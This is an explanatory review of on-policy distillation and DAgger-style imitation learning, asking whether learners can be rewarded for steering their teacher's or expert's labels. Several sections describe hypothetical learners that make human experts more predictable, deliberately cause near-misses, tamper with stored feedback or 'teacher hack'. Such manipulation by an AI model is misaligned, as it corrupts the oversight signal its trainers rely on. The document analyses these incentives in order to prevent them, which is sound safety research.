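Zu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *O2PD*, measured how well a teacher continues a student's text by having it finish solutions the student had begun. The student was Qwen3-1.7B and the teacher was Qwen3-4B, a larger model from the same family. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, the student alone solved 73.8% and the teacher alone 85.8%. The researchers cut each model's solutions at various fractions of their length and had the other model continue. The teacher's score fell as the student's opening got longer, and the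 student's score rose as the teacher's opening got longer. The paper plots these changes as curves without giving the values along them.

Once the student's opening makes up the whole solution, the teacher has nothing left to write, so its score must be near the student's 73.8%. The score therefore falls about 12 points from one end of the curve to the other however well the teacher repairs mistakes, and only the path between the ends shows how well it repairs them. A teacher that repaired every mistake would stay near 85.8% until almost the end. This teacher's score fell as the openings lengthened, so it left some mistakes unrepaired while it still had part of the solution to write.

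A second completion test compares openings from correct and incorrect solutions. In *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) used the same model as student and teacher, but gave the teacher a reference solution in its prompt. They sampled solutions to four collections of math problems from Qwen3 models of three sizes, sorted them into correct and incorrect, cut them at increasing lengths and had the teacher finish them. The teacher's accuracy fell markedly as the openings from incorrect solutions got longer, but stayed stable or improved with longer openings from correct solutions.

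The sorting also determines where these curves end, since a complete incorrect solution already contains a wrong answer. The drop in accuracy is still notable because the teacher had the reference solution in its prompt and could have abandoned the student's opening at any point. The contrast between the two groups also shows that a long stretch of student text does not by itself reduce the teacher's accuracy.

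Completion tests measure label quality only indirectly. During distillation the teacher only scores the student's tokens, so a teacher that would fail to finish a solution might still give a low score to the student's next bad step. Zu and colleagues tested the labels more directly in another experiment, where they applied the training loss to only part of each student response. Training on the first 20% of the tokens produced better students than training on all of them, and training on the last 20% produced worse ones. This fits the idea that late labels are less useful. However, the teacher and student also disagreed most near the start of a response, so there may have been more to learn there.

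### The teacher's label after an error

In *Trajectory-Refined Distillation*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) coined the term "prefix failure" for cases where guidance breaks down. A prefix has failed if it contains an error that contradicts the reference solution and no continuation can reach that solution without retracting something. They argue that the teacher's distribution then has two modes, one that continues as though the error were correct and one that turns back with a word such as "Wait" or "Actually".

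Suppose a student has written that 17 × 6 = 112, when the product is 102. The student then gives probability 0.95 to carrying on, 0.01 to "Wait" and 0.04 to everything else. The teacher gives these 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. On the token score described earlier, the teacher's log-probability minus the student's, "Wait" scores log(0.30/0.01) = 3.4 and carrying on scores log(0.60/0.95) = −0.46. The label favors the correction, but the student writes "Wait" only about once in a hundred attempts, so the high score is rarely used in training.

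Methods that compare the whole distributions avoid this sampling problem, but their effect depends on how they measure the difference. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of two sets of probabilities. Forward KL averages over the teacher's probabilities and reverse KL over the student's. In the example, a small training step on forward KL pushes "Wait" upward by an amount proportional to 0.30 − 0.01 = 0.29. Under reverse KL, the corresponding figure is about 0.04, because the student's low probability for "Wait" scales it down. Jiang and colleagues conclude that reverse KL concentrates on the failing path, while forward KL can destabilize training by forcing the student toward text it would rarely write.

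They add that even a perfect teacher could not demonstrate the whole correction on a fixed student text. After "112", it can recommend "Wait". But the student's text continues with another wrong step, and the next label applies to that continuation, so the teacher can only recommend "Wait" again and never supplies the words that should follow it.

DAgger has the same limit within a single run, because the car keeps drifting whatever label the expert gives. But once the learner has been trained to steer back, it reaches the states that follow the correction in the next round, and the expert labels those too. A student that learns to write "Wait" could benefit in the same way. Jiang and colleagues accept that such a bias can trigger self-correction, but note that the student's own ability limits how far the self-correction gets.

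Jiang and colleagues argue for the two modes but don't measure them directly. Their closest evidence comes from a teacher that had the reference solution. On the students' own text, this teacher gave about 6% to 8% of its probability to a fixed set of tokens taken from 16 correction phrases. On solutions the teacher had rewritten, it gave them less than 2%. They treat this only as a supporting diagnostic, because such words also occur in sound reasoning and an average over all positions can't show where an error occurred. They also found that the average divergence between teacher and student was small on the student's text, even for solutions with wrong final answers, so close agreement with the teacher doesn't guarantee that the student is right.

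### Lower loss with lower accuracy

If labels on flawed prefixes are poor, training mostly on such prefixes should reveal the problem. In *Correcting or Continuing?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this. They chose 1,034 of 8,000 math problems that the student solved at most 75% of the time, and trained it on 904 of them. The student was again Qwen3-1.7B, and the main teacher was Qwen3-4B. They evaluated the student on AIME24, which has 30 hard competition problems, so each is worth 3.3 points.

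| Training method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, forward KL | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| All weights, reverse KL | 46.7% | 36.7% |
| Reverse KL in a standard training library (mean of three runs) | 42.2% | 33.3% |
| Learned vectors added to the prompt | 26.7% | 20.0% |
| Learned vectors, self-distillation loss | 26.7% | 13.3% |

During training, the divergence from the teacher kept falling while test accuracy also fell. Including three further configurations, accuracy declined in all eight. If gains and losses were equally likely, all eight results would go in the same direction with probability 2 × (1/2)⁸ = 0.0078.

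That figure overstates the evidence about prefixes. One of the eight was reinforcement learning with no teacher, and another copied reference solutions, so neither tests labels given on the student's errors. The other six give a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.03, and most of them share the same 30 problems. The size of the effect is even less certain. The three runs in the standard library changed accuracy by −6.7, −20.0 and 0.0 points, and the untrained student scored from 40.0% to 46.7% when retested. On the following year's competition, AIME25, the students in the first two rows each solved one more problem than before training.

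A positive control suggests that faulty code did not cause the losses on the hard set. The same pipeline raised a weaker student from 43.6% to 48.2% on 1,319 grade-school problems, a statistically significant gain. But the control changed the student, the teacher and the difficulty, so it can't show that flawed prefixes caused the losses. Training any small model on 904 hard problems might hurt it for other reasons.

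Yang and colleagues also checked whether the teacher's probabilities could identify good prompts. They generated several rewordings of a problem and compared a score based on the teacher's likelihoods with the accuracy of the answers to each rewording. The rank correlation was −0.41, so rewordings with higher scores tended to produce fewer correct answers.

### Repetition loops

The teacher's and student's predictions still differ to some extent after an ordinary error, but in a repetition loop they match and the corrective signal vanishes. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a 7-billion-parameter student repeats itself and the teacher assigns the repeated tokens much the same probabilities as the student does.

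After a phrase has appeared many times in a row, strong and weak language models alike usually give the highest probability to the next word of the same phrase. If the student gives that word probability 0.99 and the teacher gives it 0.98, the token score is log(0.98/0.99) = −0.01. With scores this small, training barely corrects the student, even when a thousand such tokens have made the text useless.

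When Mario was stuck against an obstacle, the planner's label disagreed with the learner's action. A language-model teacher, by contrast, gives a probable continuation of the learner's text, so if the text is already looping, the teacher's label is likely to continue the loop. One printed example shows that this can happen, but not how often.

Fu and colleagues also found that the gaps between teacher and student log-probabilities vary more later in a response, with more extreme values. This seems to conflict with Zu and colleagues' finding that disagreement is greatest near the start. Both can be true, since the average gap can shrink while the gaps on a few tokens become more extreme, and the two studies used different models.

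### Whether the teacher drifts toward the student

A teacher that adapted to the student's way of writing would assign higher probabilities to the student's tokens as it read more of them. Gui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop, Where to Restart*, tested this on simulated customer-service conversations where the student uses software tools to handle retail orders. The data covered 456 tasks and 5,856 turns. The student had 4 billion parameters and the teacher had 30 billion.

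| | Change in teacher's average log-probability for the student's tokens | Change in the student–teacher gap |
|---|---|---|
| Within a turn, after about the first 150 tokens | +0.13 (from −0.78 to −0.65) | −0.25 (from 0.62 to 0.37) |
| Across turns 0 to 12 | +0.07 | −0.06 |

Within a turn, the gap clearly narrowed. Gui and colleagues take this to mean that the teacher increasingly accepts whatever the student writes, so its scores become worse at distinguishing good continuations from bad ones. A milder reading is possible. The student's own log-probability, which is the teacher's plus the gap, fell from −0.16 to −0.28, so about half of the narrowing came from the student becoming less certain of its own words. The other half came from a rise in the teacher's log-probability, but that could happen without the teacher accepting the student's errors, because longer text also makes the topic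 and style easier to predict.

The teacher's probabilities barely changed across turns. This is the best evidence against a gradual drift toward the student, but it is limited because the prompt template drops the student's reasoning from earlier turns, so the teacher never reads a growing body of it. Gui and colleagues give this as the reason the probabilities stayed nearly flat. A template that kept the reasoning might produce a different result.

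Gui and colleagues then examined 267 failed tasks in which they could identify the student's first wrong action. The teacher's probabilities for the student's tokens fell at that turn and stayed lower afterwards, while the gap between the two models widened. The shift was modest, at about 0.3 standard deviations. They conclude that the wrong action had taken the conversation outside the range where the teacher's scores are reliable. The lower probabilities may instead have been warranted, because the student was now handling the order badly.

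### Students still improve

On-policy distillation has worked despite prefix failure. In experiments by Zu and colleagues, standard on-policy distillation raised the student's average score across seven math benchmarks with each of three teachers.

| Student and teacher | Student before | Student after | Teacher | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, taught by Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.9% | 36.4% | 12% |
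| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B, taught by JustRL-1.5B | 30.9% | 34.7% | 44.4% | 28% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, taught by a Qwen3-4B with further reinforcement learning | 23.4% | 45.3% | 62.2% | 56% |

These scores somewhat overstate performance, because each comes from the best checkpoint of its run, but other groups also report gains. Fu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter student improved from 28.2% to 36.4% on five math benchmarks, where its teacher scored 56.0%. In the study by Wang and colleagues, self-distillation raised the scores of all three model sizes by 1.5 to 5.2 points. The software agents described earlier also improved.

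The averages hide some losses. The DeepSeek student's average rose, but its score on a set of olympiad problems fell from 28.0% to 18.7%. After self-distillation on math, the smallest model in Wang and colleagues' study fell from 32.8% to 18.9% on a coding benchmark, probably more because of narrow training data than flawed prefixes.

Yang and colleagues suggest that distillation works when most prefixes in the training data are correct, which would reconcile these gains with the losses on their hard problems. Prefix failure would then make some labels less useful without making the whole set misleading. A proper test would vary the share of flawed prefixes while keeping the student and the difficulty fixed.

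### Three explanations for the fall in accuracy

In the completion tests, teachers do worse after flawed openings. There are at least three possible reasons, and they have different implications for the learner's influence over its labels.

- The remaining problem is harder. Anyone who takes over a flawed solution has to find the error before finishing, so even an unbiased solver would succeed less often.
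- The text is unlike the teacher's training data. Its predictions become less reliable, but in no particular direction.
- The teacher defers to the text. It gives high probability to continuations that accept what is already written, so its mistakes lean toward the student's.

If the teacher defers to the student, the student can affect which answer the teacher gives. Under the other two explanations, the student mainly affects how often the teacher is wrong.

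The swap of openings by Zu and colleagues can't separate these explanations, because all of them predict a fall. In the split by Wang and colleagues, openings from correct solutions did no harm, so text doesn't mislead the teacher merely because a student wrote it. Their student and teacher were also the same model, which makes an unfamiliar writing style an unlikely cause. Text containing errors may still be unfamiliar in itself.

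The reference solution in the teacher's prompt also weakens the claim that the problem had become harder, but doesn't rule it out. The teacher's instructions were to derive the answer by independent reasoning and not to copy. Having a solution also helps less than one might expect. When Yang and colleagues gave their student full worked solutions to 57 problems it had always failed, it solved only 17.5% of them.

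Wang and colleagues also tracked the teacher's average entropy, which measures how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens. The average was similar on correct and incorrect solutions for about the first 100 tokens, then higher on the incorrect ones. If the teacher simply treated the student's errors as correct, its entropy should have stayed about the same. The rise fits better with text that is unfamiliar to the teacher, or with a teacher that splits its probability between continuing the student's reasoning and backtracking. But incorrect solutions come more often from hard problems, whose later steps may be uncertain even without an error.

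The customer-service results are also evidence against deference, since the teacher's probabilities for the student's text fell after a wrong action. Those errors may be easier to detect than an algebra mistake because the result of an action appears in the conversation. Repetition loops are evidence for deference, because the teacher continues the pattern even though leaving it takes no difficult reasoning. Deference may therefore be strong for surface patterns, intermediate for mathematical errors, and weak for actions with visible consequences.

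A more direct test would compare the teacher's wrong answers with the student's. If the teacher defers, its failed completions should often end in the same wrong answer as the student's original solution. If the text is only hard or unfamiliar, the answers should match no more often than common mistakes on that problem would explain. Researchers could also show the teacher the same opening as a quotation from someone else's attempt and ask it to solve the problem from scratch. The prompt would still contain the error and the unfamiliar text, but the teacher would no longer be continuing from them, so a large recovery in accuracy would point to deference.

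## Does training reward a learner for steering its labels?

A learner that can shift its expert's labels is steering them only if training reinforces the behavior that shifts them. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a post for the research organization FAR AI, Gleave considers a similar problem, in which one AI system exploits weaknesses in another that helps train it. He rates the incentive to do this as high for reinforcement learning on a learned reward model and low for imitation learning.

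A commenter under the post suggested that an imitator could still gain if it can act in the world while it learns. It could imitate badly for a while, use that time to watch people closely or make them more predictable, and then imitate them more accurately. The reply was that cloning a fixed dataset would not reward this. The loss would penalize it because people don't behave that way, and the recordings would stay the same even if people later changed.

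The reply included two exceptions. A learner might have acquired its own goal of matching people, or it might be trained by reinforcement learning that rewards it for doing what a human labeler chooses in the same state. In the second case, the training objective itself would reward making the labeler predictable. DAgger resembles reinforcement learning in that it collects new labels after every run, but it learns from them by supervised learning.

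### Three terms in the gradient

Let θ be the learner's adjustable parameters, and let ℓ(s, c) be its expected loss on the label that the expert gives in state s and context c. The average loss over the learner's own runs is

- L(θ) = Σ_s,c d(s, c) ℓ(s, c)

Both factors depend on θ, because the parameters determine where the learner's runs go as well as how it acts there. The expert's rule E(a | s, c) does not depend on θ. Writing d(s, c) as d(s) × d(c | s) and applying the product rule gives a gradient with three terms, where ∇ means the derivative with respect to θ:

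- label term: Σ_s,c d(s, c) ∇ℓ(s, c)
- state term: Σ_s ∇d(s) × (average loss at s)
- context term: Σ_s d(s) Σ_c ∇d(c | s) ℓ(s, c)

Training moves the parameters against the gradient. The label term trains the learner to match the labels it gets, the state term trains it to visit states where its loss is low, and the context term trains it to create contexts in which the expert's label for the same state is easier to match.

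A longer version of the truck example shows how these terms can conflict. The learner first either swerves or drives steadily, and the expert's label for that moment is always "drive steadily". Then come n moments behind the truck, all in the same state. The expert answers "brake" 90% of the time after a swerve and 50% of the time after steady driving. The learner always brakes behind the truck. If it swerves with probability e, its expected number of disagreements with the expert is

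- e + n × (0.5 − 0.4e) = 0.5n + (1 − 0.4n) × e

A swerve adds one disagreement with the expert and prevents 0.4 on average at each later moment, so it lowers the total if n is at least 3. With n = 10, always swerving instead of never swerving reduces the average number of disagreements per run from five to two. This is a small version of the commenter's strategy, in which bad imitation early on makes the expert easier to imitate later.

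DAgger's supervised update does not reward the swerve. The states and labels are already in the dataset when the update runs, so changing θ cannot alter them and only the label term remains. Every stored label for the first moment is "drive steadily", so training pushes e toward zero however large n is. The learner may still influence its labels by accident.

DAgger's stated goal, which is broader than this update, is to find the policy with the lowest loss on the states that policy itself brings about. The gradient of that objective includes the state term, and also the context term if the expert responds to context. Ross and colleagues explain that the learner cannot compute how its states depend on its policy and can only sample them by acting. The dependence also makes the objective non-convex, even if the loss in each state is convex, so it may have several local minima. Repeated supervised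 learning avoids this difficulty, and in doing so leaves out the two terms that could reward steering.

Forward training, an earlier method described by Ross and colleagues, rules out this kind of credit even more plainly. It trains a separate policy for each time step, starting with the first. The policy that could swerve finishes training before the expert labels the time steps behind the truck, so those labels cannot reinforce the swerve.

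### What each method holds constant

Li and colleagues write several training methods as one update. Each method maximizes the average of w(s, a) × log π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the learner's probability of action a in state s, and w is a weight. A "stop-gradient" means that training treats the states, actions and weight as constants when it computes the update.

| Method | Source of states | Source of actions | Weight w |
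|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | Expert's runs | Expert | 1 |
| DAgger-style training | Runs shared by learner and expert | Expert | 1 |
| On-policy distillation | Learner's runs | Learner | Teacher's log-probability minus student's |
| Reinforcement learning | Learner's runs | Learner | Advantage |

Every row holds the states constant, so an action's later effects can enter the update only through w. In cloning and DAgger, w is always 1. In on-policy distillation, w depends on the two models' probabilities for the current token, but not on how well the models will agree afterwards.

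The advantage in reinforcement learning normally counts all rewards from the current action to the end of the run. Suppose the learner in the truck example gets one point each time it agrees with the expert, with n = 10. A swerve earns 0 + 9 = 9 points on average, and steady driving earns 1 + 5 = 6. A learner that swerves half the time averages 7.5 points, so the swerve has an advantage of +1.5 and steady driving has −1.5. Training therefore makes swerving more common, even though it holds the states constant.

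This result requires a reward that covers later steps and measures agreement with the expert. If only the immediate label counts, a swerve scores 0 and steady driving scores 1. Li and colleagues' software agents could also learn by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on whether a patch passes its tests. That reward covers a whole session but uses no expert labels, so an agent would gain nothing by influencing an expert.

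### Loss summed over a whole text

In on-policy distillation, the gradient includes a token's effect on later tokens if the token's score includes their scores. Fu and colleagues compare two gradient estimates. The token-level estimate scores each token on its own log-ratio, while the sequence-level estimate adds the log-ratios of all later tokens. Only the sequence-level estimate follows the true gradient of the divergence between the two models' distributions over complete responses. The token-level estimate omits the current token's effect on later prefixes. Because a prefix is both state and context, this omitted effect combines the state term and the context term.

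Suppose a student can continue an argument for 1,000 tokens, diverging from the teacher by an average of 0.05 per token, for a total of 50. It could instead write one token with a divergence of 5 that leads into a passage so predictable that the models diverge by only 0.01 per token, for a total of 5 + 1,000 × 0.01 = 15. Sequence-level training favors the predictable passage, which could be a repetition loop. Token-level training penalizes the token that leads into the passage without crediting it for the lower divergence that follows.

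Practitioners mostly use the token-level version for a different reason: it is less noisy. Fu and colleagues show that the upper bound on the gradient's variance grows as T² at token level and T⁴ at sequence level, where T is the length of the text. Going from 100 to 1,000 tokens therefore raises the first bound a hundredfold and the second ten-thousandfold.

Fu and colleagues also ran a toy experiment with two tasks, in which they varied the weight on later scores from 0 (token level) to 1 (sequence level). Higher weights generally produced noisier gradients. At a weight of 1, the policy drifted and did not move consistently toward its target, which they attribute to noise. The drift would have been evidence of steering only if the policy had moved toward states where the teacher was easier to match.

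Token-level training can produce degenerate text too. Fu and colleagues saw repetition in their runs and cite a similar 2024 report by Gu and colleagues. Most of the tokens their student sampled got negative scores, so training depended heavily on the few that scored well. This made it sensitive to common filler words and short continuations that add little to an answer.

The token-level update does not reward the student for steering the teacher toward easy text, though the student might seem to be doing so. Some of the trouble also came from the two models splitting text into tokens differently, which led the teacher to give correct text low probabilities. Leaving certain special tokens out of the loss raised the student's average on five math benchmarks from 36.4% to 40.7%.

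A student can also exploit a teacher's faults without changing the teacher's answers. In reward hacking, a model scores higher on an imperfect reward model while getting worse at what the reward was meant to measure. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) call the equivalent in distillation "teacher hacking". Their experiments in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* showed that distillation can cause it, and that generating more diverse data during training reduces it. If teacher hacking came from influence over the labels, fixed data should have been safer, because a student cannot influence a fixed dataset. A student can fit a teacher's mistakes too closely through the label term alone.

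### Selecting the policy with the lowest loss

DAgger ends by choosing a policy through validation, and this step can restore the missing terms. In the theorem by Ross and colleagues, the chosen policy has the lowest loss on its own states. Suppose a developer measures this loss by running every policy and having the expert label the runs. With n = 10 in the truck example, an early policy that swerves 40% of the time has 5 − 3 × 0.4 = 3.8 expected disagreements, and a later one that swerves 10% of the time has 4.7. The developer would then choose the early policy, although it drives worse.

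This incentive is weak because the selection happens only once, among perhaps 20 policies that supervised learning produced without regard to it, and it cannot create a policy that swerves more than those already there. Dropping the selection would not weaken DAgger's guarantee, as explained in the first section.

The incentive also disappears if validation measures something that a predictable expert doesn't improve, such as laps completed. In an on-policy distillation experiment in *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed* (2026), the run with the highest task success, 0.539, had the lowest agreement with its teacher, 0.573. The control runs ended with agreement between 0.625 and 0.781. This shows that agreement and success can rank policies differently. It doesn't show that disagreement helps, because the most successful run used about three times as many teacher tokens as each control.

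Selection has more effect when developers repeat it. They may train many learners with different settings, keep the one with the lowest loss, vary its settings and train again. If they measure the loss against fresh expert labels on each learner's own runs, they will tend to keep settings that happen to make the expert's labels easier to predict.

### Experiments on hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues tested whether repeated selection can reveal an incentive that a learner's own training hides. In their first test, a learner forecasts two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, so zero is the best forecast for each. But if the forecast for the second number is above 0.5, the first number becomes exactly zero at the next step. If both numbers otherwise have a variance of 1, forecasting zero for both gives an average squared error of 2 per step. Keeping the second forecast just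 above 0.5 lowers the total to about 1.25, because the error on the first number falls from 1 to 0 while the error on the second rises from 1 to about 1.25.

Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never exploited this. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often settled on the distorted forecast. Selection between learners had restored the incentive, even though the loss function was the same and each learner still followed the gradient of its current error.

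This result supports the worry about tuning, but it probably overstates the risk from an ordinary search over settings. Population-based training copies a successful learner's parameters along with its settings many times within one training run. A developer who compares a few learning rates and retrains from scratch applies much less selection pressure.

In the second test, an agent repeatedly chooses to "defect" or "cooperate". Defecting earns 0.5 more at the current step, while cooperating raises the reward at the next step by 1. An agent trained only on its immediate reward should therefore defect, but agents often cooperated under population-based training. Some agents trained by Q-learning also cooperated. Q-learning estimates the value of each action, and these agents were trained without any selection between learners. In three of five runs, they kept cooperating about 80% to 90%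 of the time.

The Q-learning agents could not observe their previous action, which determined part of their reward. Because they usually repeated it, most of the rewards they recorded for cooperating came just after they had already cooperated. Cooperation got credit for the favorable situation that earlier cooperation had created. A driver that learns from its agreement with the expert at each step could make the same mistake. If erratic driving makes the expert predictable and the learner cannot observe that it is in such a situation, erratic actions will seem to produce more agreement than they do. Counting only immediate rewards therefore does not always hide the incentive to steer labels. DAgger avoids this particular error because it copies the expert's action and does not estimate the value of its own.

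Krueger and colleagues also simulated the news recommender described earlier, which could change both its users' interests and who used the service. They ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without. The selection added by population-based training made predictions improve faster, and it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster.

Some of that change would have happened anyway, because every recommendation in the simulation influences users. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared learners at the same level of accuracy. Population-based training caused less change than ordinary training below 60% accuracy and more change above it. They conclude that only fairly capable learners could detect the incentive.

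As a remedy, they tried context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that the benefit of one learner's action goes to the next learner. This brought undesirable behavior close to the baseline in both simple tests, although cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and selection after every step. Context swapping did not work well in the news simulation.

### A learner with a goal of its own

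The other exception in the forum reply was a learner that has acquired its own goal of matching people. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, another forum post, argues that a flexible model trained to imitate human decisions should come to approximate the process that produces them. People plan, so a good imitator would contain something like a planner. If that planner's goal was to match people over the long term, it could have a reason to make people predictable, even though the training update doesn't reward this.

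Planning to make people easier to imitate goes a step beyond imitating their plans. Cohen and Hutter doubt that imitation would produce a component that does this. DAgger would also work against it. Each time the learner swerved to influence the expert, the expert would label that moment "drive steadily", and training would make the swerve less likely. The learner could avoid this correction by using only forms of influence that the expert would use too. It could also wait until labeling had ended, but then it would have no labels left to steer.

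### Tracing the path to the loss

Everitt and colleagues identify such incentives with causal influence diagrams, which can be used to check a training setup in advance. Each diagram marks the learner's decisions and the quantity being optimized, and has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. The learner can gain by controlling a variable only if a directed path runs from a decision through that variable to the optimized quantity.

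In the truck example, the swerve affects the expert's impression, which affects the later labels and therefore the loss on them. Cloning breaks this causal path because the expert gave the labels before the learner acted. In DAgger, the swerve can affect the later labels, but the update minimizes the loss on data already collected, which a new swerve cannot change. The path is complete if training sums agreement over a run or if validation uses fresh labels. Hiding the learner's behavior from the expert prevents the swerve from affecting the expert's impression. Decoupled approval, described in the next section, instead breaks the link between the action carried out and the feedback on it.

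The test shows whether an incentive can exist, but not how strong it is or whether a learner would act on it. A path may also be harmless or useful. For example, a learner that slows down to give the expert time to answer carefully also makes its labels easier to match. The test also relies on the algorithm optimizing the marked quantity. In Krueger and colleagues' second test, a diagram for the immediate reward alone would show no reason to cooperate, but some Q-learning agents still did.

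### Whether a learner would find the strategy

According to the forum reply, even a learner rewarded for agreement would face a hard exploration problem, because it would have to try the strategy before training could reinforce it. The difficulty depends on how strongly the expert reacts and how often the learner tries the strategy. With n = 10 and the large effect in the truck example, a swerve gains 3 points per run on average, while the total after a swerve typically varies by about 1 point, so one or two swerving runs would usually be enough to reveal the gain.

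A weaker effect is much harder to find. Suppose a swerve raises the share of "brake" answers only from 50% to 52%, and 100 labels follow. The swerve then gains 100 × 0.02 − 1 = 1 point on average, but the total varies by about 5 points from run to run by chance. The learner would need about 100 swerving runs before the average gain reached twice its standard error. If it swerves in one run out of 1,000, it would need about 100,000 runs and 10 million labels behind the truck. No human expert could supply that many, and an early stage of imitation would make swerves even rarer.

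These figures are based on the assumption that influence begins with a rare mistake that training penalizes. A learner doesn't need to make such a mistake if its ordinary behavior already varies in ways that affect the expert. For example, a language model routinely samples different wordings, and a teacher model can easily score millions of them. In Krueger and colleagues' tests, failure was also more common in larger populations, because one of many learners was more likely to find the rewarded behavior by chance, and selection then copied it.

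The forum reply added that a learner with situational awareness, one that knows it is in training and how its labels arise, could quite probably find the strategy. It could work out from general knowledge that people answer differently after a near-miss, and cause one on purpose. A reward for agreement summed over a run would then reinforce the attempt, whereas under DAgger's supervised update the attempt would add another example labeled "drive steadily".

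## Procedures that keep labels independent of the learner

A learner can influence its labels only if its behavior affects what the expert perceives, the expert's answer changes as a result, and the changed answer enters training. A procedure can intervene at any of these three steps. Decoupled approval acts on the third. The learner's behavior may still distort the feedback, but training no longer credits an action for the distortion it caused.

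### Decoupled approval

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues designed the method for learners that can tamper with their own feedback (*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, 2020). The supervisor scores actions instead of naming the action to take. The score, called approval, accounts for an action's long-term consequences, so the learner only has to pick the action with the highest approval at the current step.

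In ordinary approval training, the learner receives a score for the action it has just taken, so training reinforces any action that inflates its own score. Decoupled approval is meant to prevent this.

1. In the current state, the policy draws two actions independently, one to carry out (a) and one to ask about (k).
2. The learner carries out a, which may corrupt the feedback.
3. The learner receives the supervisor's score for k, plus any corruption that a caused.
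4. Training makes k more or less likely according to this score.

In a toy problem from the paper, one action deserves a score of 1, and the other deserves 0 but adds 10 to the feedback when the learner takes it. Under ordinary approval training, the two actions receive scores of 1 and 10, so the learner learns to tamper. Under decoupled approval, a policy that tampers half the time adds 10 to half of all scores, whichever action the query is about. The good action then averages 1 + 5 = 6 and the tampering action 0 + 5 = 5, which preserves the true difference of 1.

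The proof generalizes this. Write δ(s, k) for the true approval of k in state s, and c for the corruption. A policy-gradient method multiplies the observed score by ∇log π(k | s), the direction that makes k more likely. The expected update is

- E[(δ(s, k) + c) ∇log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k | s)]

The last term splits into a product because c depends on the action taken, and the policy drew k independently of that action. The second factor is Σ_k π(k | s) ∇log π(k | s) = Σ_k ∇π(k | s), which is zero because it is the gradient of a sum that always equals 1. The expected update is therefore the same as with uncorrupted scores, but individual updates are noisier because the corruption cancels only on average.

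Pooling scores from different rounds, as DAgger pools labels, can undo the cancellation. Suppose the toy policy tampers 90% of the time in one round and 10% in the next. The good action scores 10 and tampering scores 9 in the first round, and they score 2 and 1 in the second. But most queries about tampering come from the first round, when the corruption was high. With equally many queries per round, tampering has the higher pooled average, at 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2, compared with 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 for the good action.

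Uesato and colleagues found this effect in their Q-learning version, which averages feedback from many successive policies. They correct for it by weighting each update in inverse proportion to the probability of the query. On the toy problem, the corrected method favored the good action on more than 80% of steps in 98 of 100 runs. The uncorrected method did so in 15, and ordinary approval training did so in none.

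Another test of the method used a simulated 3D world where an avatar collects apples. The world stores the feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the avatar can push. An episode counts as tampering if the stored feedback ever differs from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
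| Same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is a baseline for accidental tampering. Decoupled approval with policy gradients reached the same rate. Much of the drop from 78% comes from approval alone, because an agent that optimizes only the current step has no reason to seek out the blocks. Approval agents tampered when they came across a block on their way to the apples.

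Each figure averages two training runs. Except under standard reinforcement learning, tampering rates varied by less than 3 percentage points between runs, so the drop from 18% to 6% is probably real. In a second task, where the approval scores discouraged tampering, approval agents tampered in only 1% to 3% of episodes with or without decoupling. A trained network supplied the scores in both tasks, and training took roughly 100 million steps, far more than a person could score.

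### When the expert names an action

DAgger already separates the action taken from the feedback to some extent, because the expert names the right action whatever the learner did. But cancelling a shift common to all actions doesn't help when the expert names actions. If a bad mood lowers the expert's opinion of every action equally, the best action stays the best and the label doesn't change. A context that does change the labels must make some answers more likely and others less likely, because the probabilities add up to 1, so there is no equal shift to cancel.

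Suppose an expert behind the truck would score coasting 6 and braking 5, but erratic driving adds 3 to only the braking score. Asked to name an action, this expert switches from "coast" to "brake" after erratic driving. Decoupled approval doesn't solve the problem either. If the learner arrives erratically on a share p of its visits, braking's average score is 5 + 3p, which exceeds 6 once p is above 1/3. Uesato and colleagues accept that equal corruption is too strong an assumption for many real settings, but they suspect that weaker guarantees hold if actions that boost only their own scores are rare enough.

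Uesato and colleagues' experiments with imitation learners show that an offset that is harmless in a score can ruin a label. The simulated world stored the demonstrator's action as an integer, so bumping the blocks that held it could turn action 3 into action 4. DAgger's return fell to about half of the 14.0 it earned with secure labels, and behavior cloning's fell to about a quarter. Uesato and colleagues mainly blame their encoding of actions, so this is weak evidence about DAgger in general. They leave open the case where the learner's actions influence a demonstrator who gives feedback during training.

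A developer could replace labels with decoupled scores, but a score for one action usually conveys less information than a label naming the best action. The supervisor would also have to imagine the results of actions that were never taken. Decoupling is more practical in interfaces that must display a suggestion. If the software draws the suggestion at random from a fixed distribution, the suggestion may still bias the expert, but the bias no longer depends on the learner's policy, although many of the suggestions will be poor.

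### Blinding, shuffling and second experts

For human experts, the simplest measure is to hide the learner's proposed action. A recorded clip can end at the moment of decision, so the expert answers before seeing what the learner did next. This rules out live labeling, but the expert can pause the clip, which should reduce the delays that troubled the drone pilots. The expert may still need to see the likely effect of their own command on the screen, as those pilots did.

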